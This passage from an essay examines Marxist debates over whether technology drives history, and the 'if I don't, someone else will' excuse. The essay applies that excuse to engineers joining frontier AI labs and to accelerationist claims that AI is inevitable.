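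The manor of Marley, which belonged to Battle Abbey in southern England, shows how little the availability of a technique could matter. From the early fourteenth century, the monks used convertible husbandry there, alternating fields between crops and pasture so that the soil recovered. They farmed the manor as a single block with hired workers. They had first tried to force the free tenants into serfdom so that they could raise the rents, and bought them out only when that failed. Other English landlords almost totally ignored the method because they could increase their income by demanding more from their serfs.

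A defender of Cohen's theory can reply that Marley is a good example of fettering, since feudal relations were holding back a technique that new relations would later spread. The theory also requires only that capitalism appear somewhere and then spread. These points fairly defend the theory's long-run prediction, but they don't explain why the breakthrough came in England. The balance of power between lords and peasants can explain the differences between the three regions, but the level of technology can't, because it was broadly similar in all of them.

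Other Marxists have objected that Brenner's explanation leaves too much to chance. In a debate with Brenner, the British socialist Chris Harman complained that Brenner does not identify any force inside feudalism that pushed it towards change. This complaint matters only if there must have been such a force, and Brenner's comparison is evidence that there may not have been one. Neil Davidson argues that Marx and Engels based their theory on production and that Brenner's followers wrongly base it on property, but this objection is mainly about what Marx believed.

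Historians also dispute the facts. Patricia Croot and David Parker argued that Brenner underrated England's small farmers, and the economic historian Robert Allen later credited small independent farmers with much of the seventeenth-century rise in English crop yields. If they are right, large farms and wage labour were less important than Brenner thought. Brenner maintained, in a reply reprinted in *The Brenner Debate* (1985), that the same trends in population and trade had produced "widely divergent economic results" under different property structures. That more general claim could be true even if small farmers did much of the innovating in England, as long as they too had to compete to keep their land.

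### An interest in change and the capacity for it

Cohen expects the relations of production to change when technology outgrows them and most people would be better off under new ones. Levine and Wright reply that people may have a strong and lasting interest in a change and still lack the class capacities to make it. They define these as "those organizational, ideological and material resources available to classes in class struggle." Examples include a union's strike fund and a newspaper that workers trust.

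Levine and Wright's historical example is imperial China as Marxists traditionally described it. Officials held power centrally, the towns had no independence, merchants joined the ruling class instead of challenging it, and peasants lived in scattered communities that could not act together. This order was incompatible with further technical progress, but no class could replace it, so China stagnated. This account is historically doubtful, since China led the world in several technologies for centuries. But Levine and Wright need only show that such a society is possible, because Cohen's theory implies that a mismatch between technology and property will eventually be resolved.

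Cohen suggested two ways an interest could produce the capacity to act on it. A class that promises better production will attract allies from other classes, and economic crises will make workers more militant. Levine and Wright find both suggestions too weak. People disillusioned with their rulers do not become organised as a result, and they may not blame the economic system. The argument about crises also fits badly with Cohen's own view of advanced capitalism, which is that it uses its technology wastefully, not that its crises must get worse.

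New technology can even reduce workers' capacities. Levine and Wright, writing in 1980, observed that better telecommunications and transport let employers spread production across countries and play one workforce off against another. They also noted that governments had acquired better equipment for putting down revolts, and that managers had taken over technical knowledge workers would need to run production themselves. Other changes, such as bringing workers together in large factories, increased workers' capacities. Levine and Wright conclude that technical progress has no single effect on the strength of the working class.

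Even a well-organised class might decide that a revolution would do it more harm than good. Each member also faces the free-rider problem. A worker would gain from a successful revolution whether or not she took part, and taking part could get her killed while hardly affecting the outcome. Levine and Wright think people overcome this problem when they join a struggle to express anger or loyalty, and not just for what they will get out of it. A theory of revolution then has to explain where those motives come from, and wasteful use of machinery is not an obvious source.

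Levine and Wright do allow technology some influence. A country may lose a war because its technology is backward, and revolutions often follow defeat because a defeated state is less able to repress its people. Stagnant productive forces can therefore lead to revolution, but here the link depends on generals, armies and foreign enemies, none of which appear in Cohen's premises.

### Elster's demand for a mechanism

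Cohen holds that relations of production exist because they would promote the growth of productive power. He thinks we can accept this kind of functional explanation before we know how it works, as naturalists did before Darwin. But Elster thinks a functional explanation in social science is incomplete until it identifies the actions and feedback through which a beneficial effect sustains its cause.

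One of his reasons is that a third factor can create a misleading correlation. Suppose countries tend to adopt patent laws just when such laws would speed up invention. That benefit may not be why they adopt them. A growing merchant class might make invention more profitable and also lobby for patents to keep out competitors. The laws would then arrive at the right time to speed up invention, but no one would have passed them for that purpose. To tell the two explanations apart, a historian has to find out who wanted the laws and why.

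According to Roemer's introduction, Elster and Cohen agreed that historical change must ultimately work through the rational behaviour of individuals. They disagreed about whether an event can be explained without understanding that process. Elster wanted Marxists to replace functional explanations with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Cohen replied that game theory could explain the battles of the class struggle but not why one class wins the war.

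Cohen is right that good evidence for a cause can come before knowledge of the mechanism. Doctors knew that smoking caused lung cancer before they knew how, but they had observed very large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. There have been few great transitions between kinds of society, and some influenced others, so it is hard to rule out coincidences and third factors without tracing the steps from cause to effect. By 1983 Cohen was no longer sure how one could tell whether historical materialism was true.

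### Machines that power has already shaped

If technology explains who holds power in a society, it should not itself be a product of that power. Some critics think technology and power can't be separated even in principle. In *Marxism and the Dialectical Method*, the philosopher Sean Sayers (1984) argues that a machine is a productive force only within relations that allow people to use it productively. Outside them it is just a physical object. Sayers also argues that cooperation is itself productive, citing Napoleon's remark that two Mameluke horsemen were more than a match for three Frenchmen, but a thousand disciplined Frenchmen would beat fifteen hundred Mamelukes.

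Cohen has a reasonable answer to this. An engineer can estimate what a machine would produce under different owners, even though it needs people around it, and that is enough to distinguish the machine from its ownership. He also counted knowledge of how to organise work as a productive force, but excluded the relations of ownership and command under which people apply that knowledge. The harder question is whether employers choose which machines get built partly to keep control over their workers.

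Raniero Panzieri, an Italian Marxist who founded the journal *Quaderni Rossi*, argued in 1961 that capitalists' need to control labour had shaped the machinery and planning of the modern factory from the start. His opponents on the Italian left thought that technical progress was rational in itself and that capitalists merely misused it, so socialists could one day take over the factories as they stood. Panzieri replied that workers who did so would also take over a system for commanding them.

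The American writer Harry Braverman developed a similar argument in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He drew on Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century principle that dividing a job lets an employer pay for skill only where the job requires it. Suppose a task takes eight hours, only two of which need a skilled worker, and skilled workers earn $10 an hour and unskilled workers $5. One skilled worker doing the whole job costs $80. If the employer splits the job, the skilled part costs $20 and the rest $30, or $50 in all. The work still takes eight hours, so productive power has not grown by Cohen's measure, which is based on labour time. But the employer saves $30, and the unskilled workers are easier to replace.

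Braverman thought managers had used this principle to separate planning work from doing it, and that this had reduced skills across the economy. Later sociologists objected that he had paid little attention to workers' resistance, and that many employers found it more profitable to give workers discretion. New industries also created new skills. His claim that skills declined overall is therefore doubtful, but the arithmetic still shows that the most profitable way to organise work need not be the most productive.

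The best-known case study, the historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984), describes how American industry automated machine tools, which cut metal parts. Two methods were available soon after the Second World War. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while a device recorded the machine's movements on tape, and the machine could then repeat them to make copies. In numerical control, programmers in an office described the part mathematically and converted this into instructions for the machine. Record-playback relied on the machinist's skill, which numerical control was expected to move off the shop floor.

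General Electric built a working record-playback system in the 1940s, but industry did not widely adopt it. The US Air Force paid to develop numerical control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and later bought more than a hundred of the machines for its contractors' factories. Noble argued that numerical control did not win by competing openly on cost. The Air Force could afford an expensive system, engineers liked its mathematical elegance, and managers hoped it would free them from depending on skilled and often unionised machinists.

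The case shows that engineers had more than one workable design, and that their funders' preferences influenced which one they developed. It is less clear how much managers' desire for control contributed. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curved surfaces, which were very hard to cut by hand, so a recording of a machinist's movements would have been of limited use. Programs were also easier to revise than recordings. Because firms stopped developing record-playback early, nobody knows how good it could have become.

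Numerical control did not always give managers what they wanted, either. Noble himself reported that the machines often needed skilled operators to prevent expensive mistakes. When Arndt Sorge and colleagues compared British and West German factories in the early 1980s, they found that German firms were more likely to let shop-floor workers program later, computerised versions of the machines. Similar machines went with different ways of organising work, which counts against both technological determinism and the idea that the design settled who would be in control.

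Cohen could accept all of this and say that his theory concerns how much productive power a society has, not which of two comparable designs it uses. But he also says that technology explains the relations of production because certain relations suit it. If employers choose machines that suit the existing relations, part of that fit comes from the relations. Noble's case does not show how large a part, and evidence from one industry over a few decades can't settle what happens over centuries.

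### Popper on knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper rejected the whole project of predicting history. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.

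The second premise relies on the logical point that, as Popper put it, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." MacIntyre later illustrated this with an imagined conversation in the Stone Age. One person predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years, and a friend asks what a wheel is. To explain the prediction, the speaker has to describe the rim, the spokes and the axle, and in doing so invents the wheel.

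The argument applies to the theory that Cohen published two decades later, because Cohen treats useful knowledge as the part of the productive forces with the most room to grow. But it does not refute the development thesis, which says only that productive power tends to increase. Nobody can state next century's discoveries today, but people can predict that there will be some, or even that they will make a known task cheaper. Someone in 1900 could have predicted faster ways to cross the Atlantic without being able to design a jet engine. Popper also said that his argument did not exclude every kind of social prediction, and he gave economists' conditional forecasts as an example.

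The primacy thesis is more vulnerable. To predict which relations of production will suit a future technology, one needs to know a lot about that technology, such as whether it will work best in a few enormous plants or in millions of homes, and whether it will need educated workers or hardly any workers. Cohen's expectation that socialism would follow capitalism depended on such details. A theorist can avoid this difficulty by using the primacy thesis only to explain the past, but then can't use it to show what is bound to happen next.

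### Repairs to the theory

According to Chibber, the most demanding part of Cohen's theory is the claim that new relations will be the best ones for further growth. Like Levine and Wright, he calls this the optimality thesis. Without it, any of several systems might replace a failing one, and something other than technology would have to explain which one did. Chibber examines two attempts to rescue the theory, one that looks for a mechanism that could select the best system and one that gives up optimality.

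The sociologist Alan Carling proposed competition between societies as the mechanism. Medieval Europe had many states, several kinds of feudalism, and repeated population crises that weakened the existing order. Carling argued that, sooner or later, one of those crises would turn an English type of feudalism into capitalism. The new system would then spread, because a more productive society can support larger armies and undersell its rivals. Capitalism could spread this way without anyone choosing it for its productivity, just as a useful trait spreads without any animal choosing it. Carling could therefore accept Brenner's account of how capitalism began and still keep a version of Cohen's primacy thesis.

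The theory works best for capitalism, whose lead in productivity was enormous. Chibber doubts that it works for earlier transitions, when the differences were much smaller. Military strength depends on tactics, political organisation and size as well as productivity, and Carling admitted that a large empire with poor technology could defeat a small, more advanced neighbour. Even after a victory, the winners would have to rebuild the losers' economy, which few early states had the power to do. The losers' rulers might instead copy a more productive system, but that could mean dismantling the arrangements that kept them in power. Carling eventually claimed only that competition gives history "a bias weaker than a tendency but considerably stronger than nothing at all".

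Erik Olin Wright, Andrew Levine and the philosopher Elliott Sober took the other approach in *Reconstructing Marxism*, dropping optimality and proposing that productive power is "sticky downwards", meaning that it may rise or stay the same but rarely falls. According to Chibber, they argue that history still has a direction if a society is more likely to stay at its current level than to fall back, if a more productive set of relations is available, and if the society is more likely to move to it than to fall back.

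An example with invented numbers shows how a direction could emerge from these conditions. Suppose that in any century a society has a 90% chance of staying at its level, a 7% chance of moving up a step and a 3% chance of moving down one. Over fifty centuries, such societies would average 3.5 rises and 1.5 falls, a net gain of two steps, though most centuries would bring no change and some societies would decline.

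The argument for primacy requires that productivity be more likely to rise than to fall. Wright, Levine and Sober support this by arguing that few people benefit from lower productivity, while some always benefit from higher productivity because it saves them toil. Chibber accepts the first claim but thinks the second is too weak. Peasants gain nothing from a better plough if the lord takes the extra grain, and they may lose if he uses it to hire more soldiers. Rulers may also block a technique that would make producers more independent. Chibber therefore thinks the argument supports only what he calls minimalist historical materialism, the view that societies tend to keep their productive power but need not increase it.

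As a further defence, Wright suggested that growing productive power might at least make better relations of production more likely each time a crisis comes. Chibber compares this with how growing labour movements made welfare states more likely, even though other events determined the date and form of each one. He accepts that explanation because workers wanted welfare states and were gaining the power to demand them, but he finds no similar link between productive power and new relations of production. A richer society has more resources, though they may go to people who want to preserve the existing order.

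Chibber concludes that each repair makes the theory more believable by reducing how much technology explains. In Cohen's version, the level of the productive forces determines which system replaces a failing one. In the minimalist version, it only rules out successors that would cause a serious decline, and class struggle determines which of the rest emerges. His conclusion seems right about transitions before capitalism, but he shows more convincingly that technology leaves the outcome open than that class struggle determines it. "Class struggle" may be too narrow a name for the cause, since Brenner's own comparison includes plague and foreign trade, and Carling's includes war.

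### What survives of the thesis

People do tend to keep useful techniques. Chibber points out that major non-Marxist theorists of history, including Ernest Gellner and Michael Mann, also hold that technical knowledge accumulates and that large losses are rare. But after Roman rule ended in Britain in the early fifth century, potters there stopped using the wheel for more than two hundred years, because the towns and trade that had supported their workshops had collapsed. Such losses usually follow the breakdown of a whole economy. A society in good order much less often abandons a technique that most of its members find useful.

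If only this part of the thesis holds, it makes rather little inevitable. It gives good reason to expect a technique to last once many people depend on it, but not to expect that they will develop a more advanced one. A society could keep everything it knows how to do and remain at the same level for a thousand years. People may also ignore useful techniques they know about, as the landlords did with convertible husbandry. And the claim doesn't determine who will own a technology or which version of it they will build.

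Brenner's argument supports the claim that where producers must compete to survive, they will keep looking for cheaper methods even if none of them wants the race to continue. A firm that stops will usually lose its place to another, so technical progress can be very hard for any single producer to resist. But on Brenner's account, this pressure comes from property relations that people established through particular struggles, and it would weaken if those relations changed.

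## If it will happen anyway, does it matter what anyone does?

For well over a century, critics have asked Marxists why anyone should struggle for socialism if it is inevitable, and some Marxists have asked themselves the same question. In 1995 the British socialist John Molyneux asked how Marxists could believe that laws govern history and still think revolutionary activity matters. An engineer who fears advanced AI, believes that someone will build it anyway and has a job offer from a frontier lab faces a similar question. Both the socialist and the engineer think their own choice won't change what happens. The socialist, who welcomes the outcome, may therefore feel free to do nothing, while the engineer may feel free to take the job despite fearing the result.

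G. A. Cohen grew up with this puzzle. When he was about twelve, he met Tim Buck, the general secretary of the Canadian Communist Party, and was dazzled because he assumed Buck knew when socialism would come to Canada. But he never imagined that Buck would simply watch it come. In his lecture *The Development of Socialism from Utopia to Science*, Cohen explained the classical Marxist view by comparing it to pregnancy, in which a woman may know roughly when her baby is due and still want a midwife.

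### Plekhanov's arithmetic

Plekhanov thought a socialist who does nothing because the revolution is inevitable has made a mistake in arithmetic. Suppose a set of circumstances, S, will bring about an event at a certain time. If S includes my efforts, *a*, and I do nothing, only S − *a* remains. Somebody else may contribute an effort, *b*, and if *b* equals *a*, the event still happens on time. If nobody does, it happens later or less fully, or perhaps not at all.

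The forecaster has also made an error by counting on the work of someone who stopped working after hearing the forecast. An accurate forecast would have to subtract the effort lost when people hear it and relax, and add the extra effort of those it encourages.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to join, because that decision depends on whether someone equally capable would step in. Plekhanov didn't think a committed revolutionary would need to ask. He had in mind people like Martin Luther ("Here I stand, I can do no other"), who see no other way to act and don't want one. In a 1988 essay, the philosopher William Shaw called Plekhanov's treatment of free will unsatisfactory but found him more insightful on how much individuals matter in history. That seems fair, since Luther's state of mind doesn't help people who are still deciding.

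Plekhanov argued that even famous individuals are more replaceable than they look. If a falling brick had killed Robespierre in January 1793, someone else would have led his party, which might have lost power a few months earlier or later. If a bullet had killed Napoleon in Italy, another ambitious general would have become France's military ruler. Plekhanov thought an "optical illusion" hides this. Once Napoleon held the position, nobody else could show they were able to fill it, so we credit him personally with the power of the movement that raised him. Inventors and scientists benefit from a similar illusion, because when one of them solves a problem, the others who might have solved it move on to something else.

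The illusion is probably real, but Plekhanov's example also shows how much a replacement can change. He conceded that another general might have been more peaceful and might not have turned all of Europe against France. Plekhanov considered this a detail, since the French middle class would have ended up in power either way. But the Napoleonic Wars killed several million people, so Napoleon was replaceable only if the question is which class ended up ruling France.

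### From "workers will act" to "I should act"

Cohen addressed the puzzle in a chapter of *History, Labour, and Freedom* (1988) on historical inevitability and revolutionary agency. He answers that the revolution is only conditionally inevitable, so a person can consistently predict it and take part in it. But the fact that enough workers will act does not by itself give any one worker a reason to join them.

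The economist Gordon Tullock argued that a rational worker would stay at home. Bertram and Carling (2016), in *Zabrnięcie w rewolucję*, the Polish version of a 1998 paper on free riding and revolution, give his argument in a formula that Shaw had simplified:

R = PB + D − C

R is what a worker can expect to gain by joining. P is the chance that her joining decides the result, B is what a successful revolution is worth to her, and D and C are what she personally gains and loses by taking part. Suppose success is worth $1 million to her and she has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it. PB is then $1, which is very little compared with the risk of prison. This is the free-rider problem that Levine and Wright raised, and it is serious for Cohen because he bases his prediction on what rational workers will do. If they stay at home, he no longer has grounds for it.

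Bertram and Carling reply that the formula implies that large groups never act together, when they often do. Strikers punish strikebreakers, activists enjoy one another's company, and some people join on principle. Bertram and Carling doubt that any of these motives could bring a majority into a revolution. They think the mistake is to imagine a single decision for or against overthrowing the state. People join a strike or a neighbourhood committee, see how many others have come, and decide again the next day. In their models of this process, the number taking part may settle, swing back and forth or vary chaotically. Rational people can therefore end up in a revolution without having planned one, but if turnout can be chaotic, nobody can justifiably call the revolution inevitable.

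The calculation also changes if the worker cares about other people. Tullock and the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Allen Buchanan thought that even an altruist would stay at home, because her chance of being decisive is so small. Tännsjö (2007), in *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution*, replies that a small chance can be worth taking when the outcome affects enough people. If a revolution would improve five million lives and her chance of deciding it is one in a million, her expected contribution equals improving five lives for certain. Her chance may also be higher than it seems, since movements need many kinds of work and few people may be able to do hers. The revolution may also turn out slightly better for everyone if more people take part.

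Believing that the revolution is inevitable weakens this reason to join. If it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding without her, she can't raise that chance by more than a tenth of a percentage point. But she can still reduce the hardship involved. Marx described the task of socialist politics as "shortening and lessening the birth pangs" of the new society. Bertram and Carling report that Cohen proposed a solution of this kind in 1988, in which workers join the struggle to lighten the burden on others. If eight people can and will push a broken-down bus to the top of a hill, a ninth doesn't affect whether the bus gets there but makes the work easier for the others.

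Cohen's solution gives one person a reason to act even when the outcome is certain. Bertram and Carling class it as a moral solution, and point out that Marx expected workers to bring about socialism because it was in their interest, not because they were pursuing a moral ideal. They also doubt that moral conviction would move enough people. The solution therefore works better as advice to an individual than as support for the prediction. People who oppose an outcome they can't prevent can use the same advice, because they may still be able to make it less harmful.

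### Does certainty breed passivity?

Cohen later rejected the comparison with midwives. In *Hegel in Marx*, the next lecture in the series, he called it "patently false" and said it had done a lot of damage. Midwives don't design babies, so Marxists who saw themselves as midwives had not thought hard enough about what a socialist economy should look like. He accepted that someone could believe in inevitability and still take great care over the transition. But he thought the belief encouraged carelessness, because when people are sure of finding an answer, "it's easy to think you've already got it."

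The German critic Walter Benjamin had made a harsher version of this charge in his theses *On the Concept of History*, written in early 1940 when he was a refugee in France, a few months after Hitler and Stalin signed their pact. In the eleventh thesis he wrote that nothing had corrupted German workers so much as the belief that they were "moving with the current". He argued that they saw technical development as the source of that current, and so easily came to treat factory work as a political achievement in itself, regardless of who controlled the factory or what it did to the people inside.

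In other theses Benjamin attacked the Social Democrats' idea that progress is automatic. He thought this view of history had helped fascism, because fascism's opponents treated it as a passing interruption. In his notes for the theses he revised Marx's description of revolutions as the locomotives of history, suggesting that perhaps they are the passengers reaching for the emergency brake.

Benjamin did not try to show that faith in progress caused the German left's defeat, and the historical evidence for that claim is mixed. In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen removed the Social Democratic government of Prussia, Germany's largest state, and its leaders went to court instead of calling a general strike. This looks like the passivity Benjamin described, but employers could easily have replaced strikers because more than five million Germans were out of work, and the Social Democrats and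 the Communists were bitter enemies. Confidence in the future may have made caution easier to accept without being its main cause.

The psychological research that Tännsjö reviews gives Benjamin some support. People who expect their situation to improve soon tend to put up with it. But people who think it hopeless rarely act together, and they are more likely to join a movement that shows signs of succeeding. So a movement probably does best when people believe it can win if they join. The American socialist Hal Draper made a similar distinction in *The 'Inevitability of Socialism'* (1947). He was convinced that the socialist revolution would triumph, but said that this was "not the same as saying that the socialist revolution is inevitable."

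### If I don't do it, someone else will

The replaceability argument says that doing something makes no difference because someone else would do it anyway. As an excuse for taking a harmful job, it runs roughly like this:

1. If I refuse the job, someone else will take it.
2. That person will do the same work, as soon and as well as I would have.
3. So my refusing would make no difference to what happens.
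4. It is not wrong to do something that makes no difference to what happens.
5. So it is not wrong for me to take the job.

When someone refuses a job, someone else will often take it, since most jobs have more than one qualified applicant. But the person who takes it usually leaves another job, and somebody may leave a third job to fill that one. At the end of the chain, some work probably goes undone or some employer pays more to get it done. If the last vacancy is on a similar harmful project, the refusal has set that project back slightly.

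The claim that the replacement will be as good and as quick is much harder to establish. An employer who offered someone the job presumably preferred that person to the next candidate. The runner-up may be slower, or more enthusiastic about the harmful part of the work.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper called *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He argued that people who use it overlook side effects, such as the example they set, and ignore harms too small to notice. In his best-known case, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one plate of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry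 as before. Glover answers that when it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm.

The bean example shows that a small difference is still a difference. It doesn't settle the case of a perfect replacement, where the villagers would lose the same beans whether or not a particular bandit took part. In that case, a critic has to argue that an act can be wrong even if it makes no difference.

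Bernard Williams had described such a case two years earlier, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes these weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will probably pursue the research more zealously. Someone who counts only consequences would tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice neglected George's integrity, meaning the connection between what he does and the commitments he has built his life around. In his view, George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't for the other man's.

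Glover was wary of refusals on these grounds because the person refusing may care more about having clean hands than about the victims. That worry is strongest in George's case, since the world would probably be a little safer if he took the job. It is weaker when the replacement would do exactly the same work, because the victims then lose nothing by the refusal and the person refusing has at least avoided taking part.

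In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act makes no difference by itself. This reasoning applies to a team of engineers, none of whom is essential to the project. It applies less neatly to an engineer who would be replaced if she turned the job down, because her replacement hasn't done anything yet. Still, it would be strange if a gangster could make murder permissible by keeping a second killer on call. If he can't, then an act doesn't have to make a difference to be wrong.

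### What a month's delay is worth

Many refusals make a difference, even when the project is nearly certain to go ahead. Suppose an engineer is offered a job helping to build a chemical plant whose pollution will kill ten people a month. The plant is due to open in ten years and run for ten years, until a law already passed forces it to close. It has a 99% chance of opening, so if she takes the job, the expected number of deaths is 99% of 1,200, or 1,188.

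| What happens if she refuses | Expected deaths | Change |
|---|---|---|
| An equal replaces her at once | 1,188 | None |
| The plant opens a month late | 1,178 | 10 fewer |
| Its chance of opening falls from 99% to 98% | 1,176 | 12 fewer |
| A careless replacement makes it 5% deadlier | 1,247 | 59 more |

She could be right that the plant will almost certainly open and still save about ten lives by refusing, because her refusal delays the opening or makes it less likely. However, a month's delay saves these ten lives only because the closing date is fixed. If the plant would run for ten years whenever it opened, a delay would mostly postpone the deaths.

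Replacement reduces these benefits but may not eliminate them. If there is a 95% chance that someone equivalent replaces her immediately and a 5% chance that the plant opens a month late, refusing saves half a life on average, which is still a lot to weigh against a better salary. But the careless replacement in the last row would do far more harm than a month's delay would prevent. If she has good evidence that such a person would replace her, she has a reason to take the job, though Williams might still think she should refuse.

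### Joining or refusing a frontier lab

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 and told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

Hinton is probably right that someone else would have developed the technology if he hadn't. In 2012 he and two of his students won an image-recognition contest with a neural network trained on graphics chips, which persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks. A Swiss group led by Jürgen Schmidhuber had already won smaller contests with similar methods in 2011. But Hinton may well have brought the change forward by a year or more, and one of the students, Ilya Sutskever, went on to co-found OpenAI. Hinton's excuse depends on how quickly someone else would have done the work, and he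 didn't say how long he thought it would have taken.

Pay is some evidence of how hard researchers are to replace. In 2025 Meta offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years, according to the *New York Times*. A company wouldn't pay that much if someone equally good would work for an ordinary salary. The writer Luke Drago has remarked that people who proclaim AI progress inevitable still recruit. However, a company may pay that much to get ahead of its rivals. If Deitke had gone to another lab, Meta would have lost a great deal, but AI as a whole might have advanced just as fast.

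Some people join AI labs because they expect to do the work better than whoever would replace them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was going to Anthropic to help shape the character of its model, Claude. He wrote that the technology such companies are building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future. Anyone who joins a lab to make AI safer has to believe that they are hard to replace in safety work. If they also help make AI more powerful, and excuse it by saying someone else would do it, they have to believe that they are easy to replace in that work. Both beliefs may be true, but anyone who holds them needs evidence that people who can make AI more powerful are much easier to find than people who can make it safer.

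Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI could hire another researcher, and its work continued without him. But he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, and so risked losing shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them, which his replacement could not have achieved by doing his old job well.

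It also matters whether a researcher's work speeds up rival labs. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a method for training AI from people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Christiano hoped it would make AI safer. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT helpful and easy to talk to. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, competitors rushed to release their own chatbots.

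Christiano defended the research in January 2023 by arguing that cruder methods could have achieved much of the same effect. He also argued that the more valuable the technique became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. He may be right that the method would have arrived soon anyway. But if his work brought ChatGPT's launch forward by even a few months, it probably brought forward the competitors' response too, so counting only OpenAI's progress would miss much of the work's effect.

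## Who says AI is inevitable, on the left and on the right

An engineer who takes a job because someone else would build the system anyway is relying on a belief that others have developed in more detail. The best known of them are the accelerationists, writers who want technological change to go faster. Some want capitalism to speed up too, while others want technology to help replace it. The Chinese Communist Party also has an official doctrine about technology and history, taken from Marx. Most of these authors make a weaker claim than people think, which is that the process has a strong tendency to continue. They also urge readers to help it along, so they evidently believe that people can affect it.

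### Nick Land's runaway process

The British philosopher Nick Land comes closest to saying that nobody can stop AI progress. He taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, later moved to Shanghai, and became a leading writer of the "Dark Enlightenment", an anti-democratic movement on the right. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (Land, 2017) starts from the difference between negative and positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room's temperature about the same, turning the heating down when the room gets too warm. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

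Land thinks commerce and industry amplify each other. Suppose a mill owner spends £100 on machines, earns £110 with them, and spends all of that on more machines. After 25 rounds at the same rate of return, the £100 has become more than £1,000. As with Brenner's tenant farmers, competition forces rivals to keep up. Land describes humanity as this process's "temporary host, not its master".

Land considers this whole process unstoppable, and AI is one of several technologies he expects it to bring. He gives no date for any of them. He thinks it is already too late for politics to stop the process, because deliberation takes time and faster change leaves less of it: "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long." He therefore asks very little of his readers, and thinks the point of analysing capitalism is "to do more of it".

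But positive feedback lasts only until something interrupts it. Epidemics also grow by positive feedback, and vaccination can end them. Land knows that capitalism has brakes, but his case depends on the factual claim that they are too slow to matter. There is evidence against that claim from the spring of 2020, when governments closed much of the world economy within weeks because they feared a virus. They may not fear AI that much, but then they would fail to act because they weren't alarmed enough or couldn't agree, rather than because they had too little time.

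### Andreessen and the effective accelerationists

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, he borrowed the idea of a "techno-capital machine" from Land, who thought the process used people for its own ends, but described it as making them richer. Fortune (2023) quoted his belief that this machine of markets and innovation "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward". In a passage reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *Why Are Our Tech Overlords Who Promise Utopia So Eager to Build* (2025), he added that the spiral had run for hundreds of years "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites".

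Andreessen's other statements imply that AI can be held back, although these lines, taken alone, suggest that opposition to technology never works. He wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and he called it "a form of murder" to prevent an AI that would have saved people. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* took its headline from that passage. He also rejected determinism. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein* (Hagy, 2023) quotes his statement that people are "masters of technology, not mastered by technology". His claim is best understood as a long-run one, that technology keeps advancing where markets are free. The pace depends on politics, so he wants people to build things and to resist regulation.

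His firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted the 2023 podcast *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* under the label "Perennial". In 2025 the firm also helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favour strict AI laws. That spending makes most sense if such laws could slow AI, or at least the companies the firm has invested in.

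Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its main author was the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos". The movement's name plays on effective altruism, a movement many of whose members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Verdon started from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and disperse more of it. Verdon saw life, markets and AI as successively better ways of doing this. He concluded that people who try to stop AI are fighting a tendency of the universe and should speed it up instead.

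England's hypothesis is about things like molecules in sunlight. Even if it is correct, a government could refuse permits for data centres without breaking any law of physics. A physical tendency is also not a reason to assist it, and people put out forest fires even though they disperse energy very effectively.

The movement's ideas have allies in government. *The Stories We Govern By* describes President Trump's January 2025 order on American leadership in AI as a shift towards accelerationist rhetoric, but cautions that nobody has shown how such ideas reach policymakers. The legal scholar Zheng Ge sees a wider influence. In *After $470 Billion Evaporated* (2026), an interview with the Chinese magazine Wenhua Zongheng, he argues that accelerationism, the Dark Enlightenment and effective altruism all treat technology as an independent force and democratic politics as an obstacle that slows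 it down. This describes Land well but is less fair to effective altruists, many of whom have asked governments to slow AI down.

In 2025, the founders of the start-up Mechanize argued that the future of AI is already written, a plainer claim of inevitability than Andreessen's.

### Taking automation over

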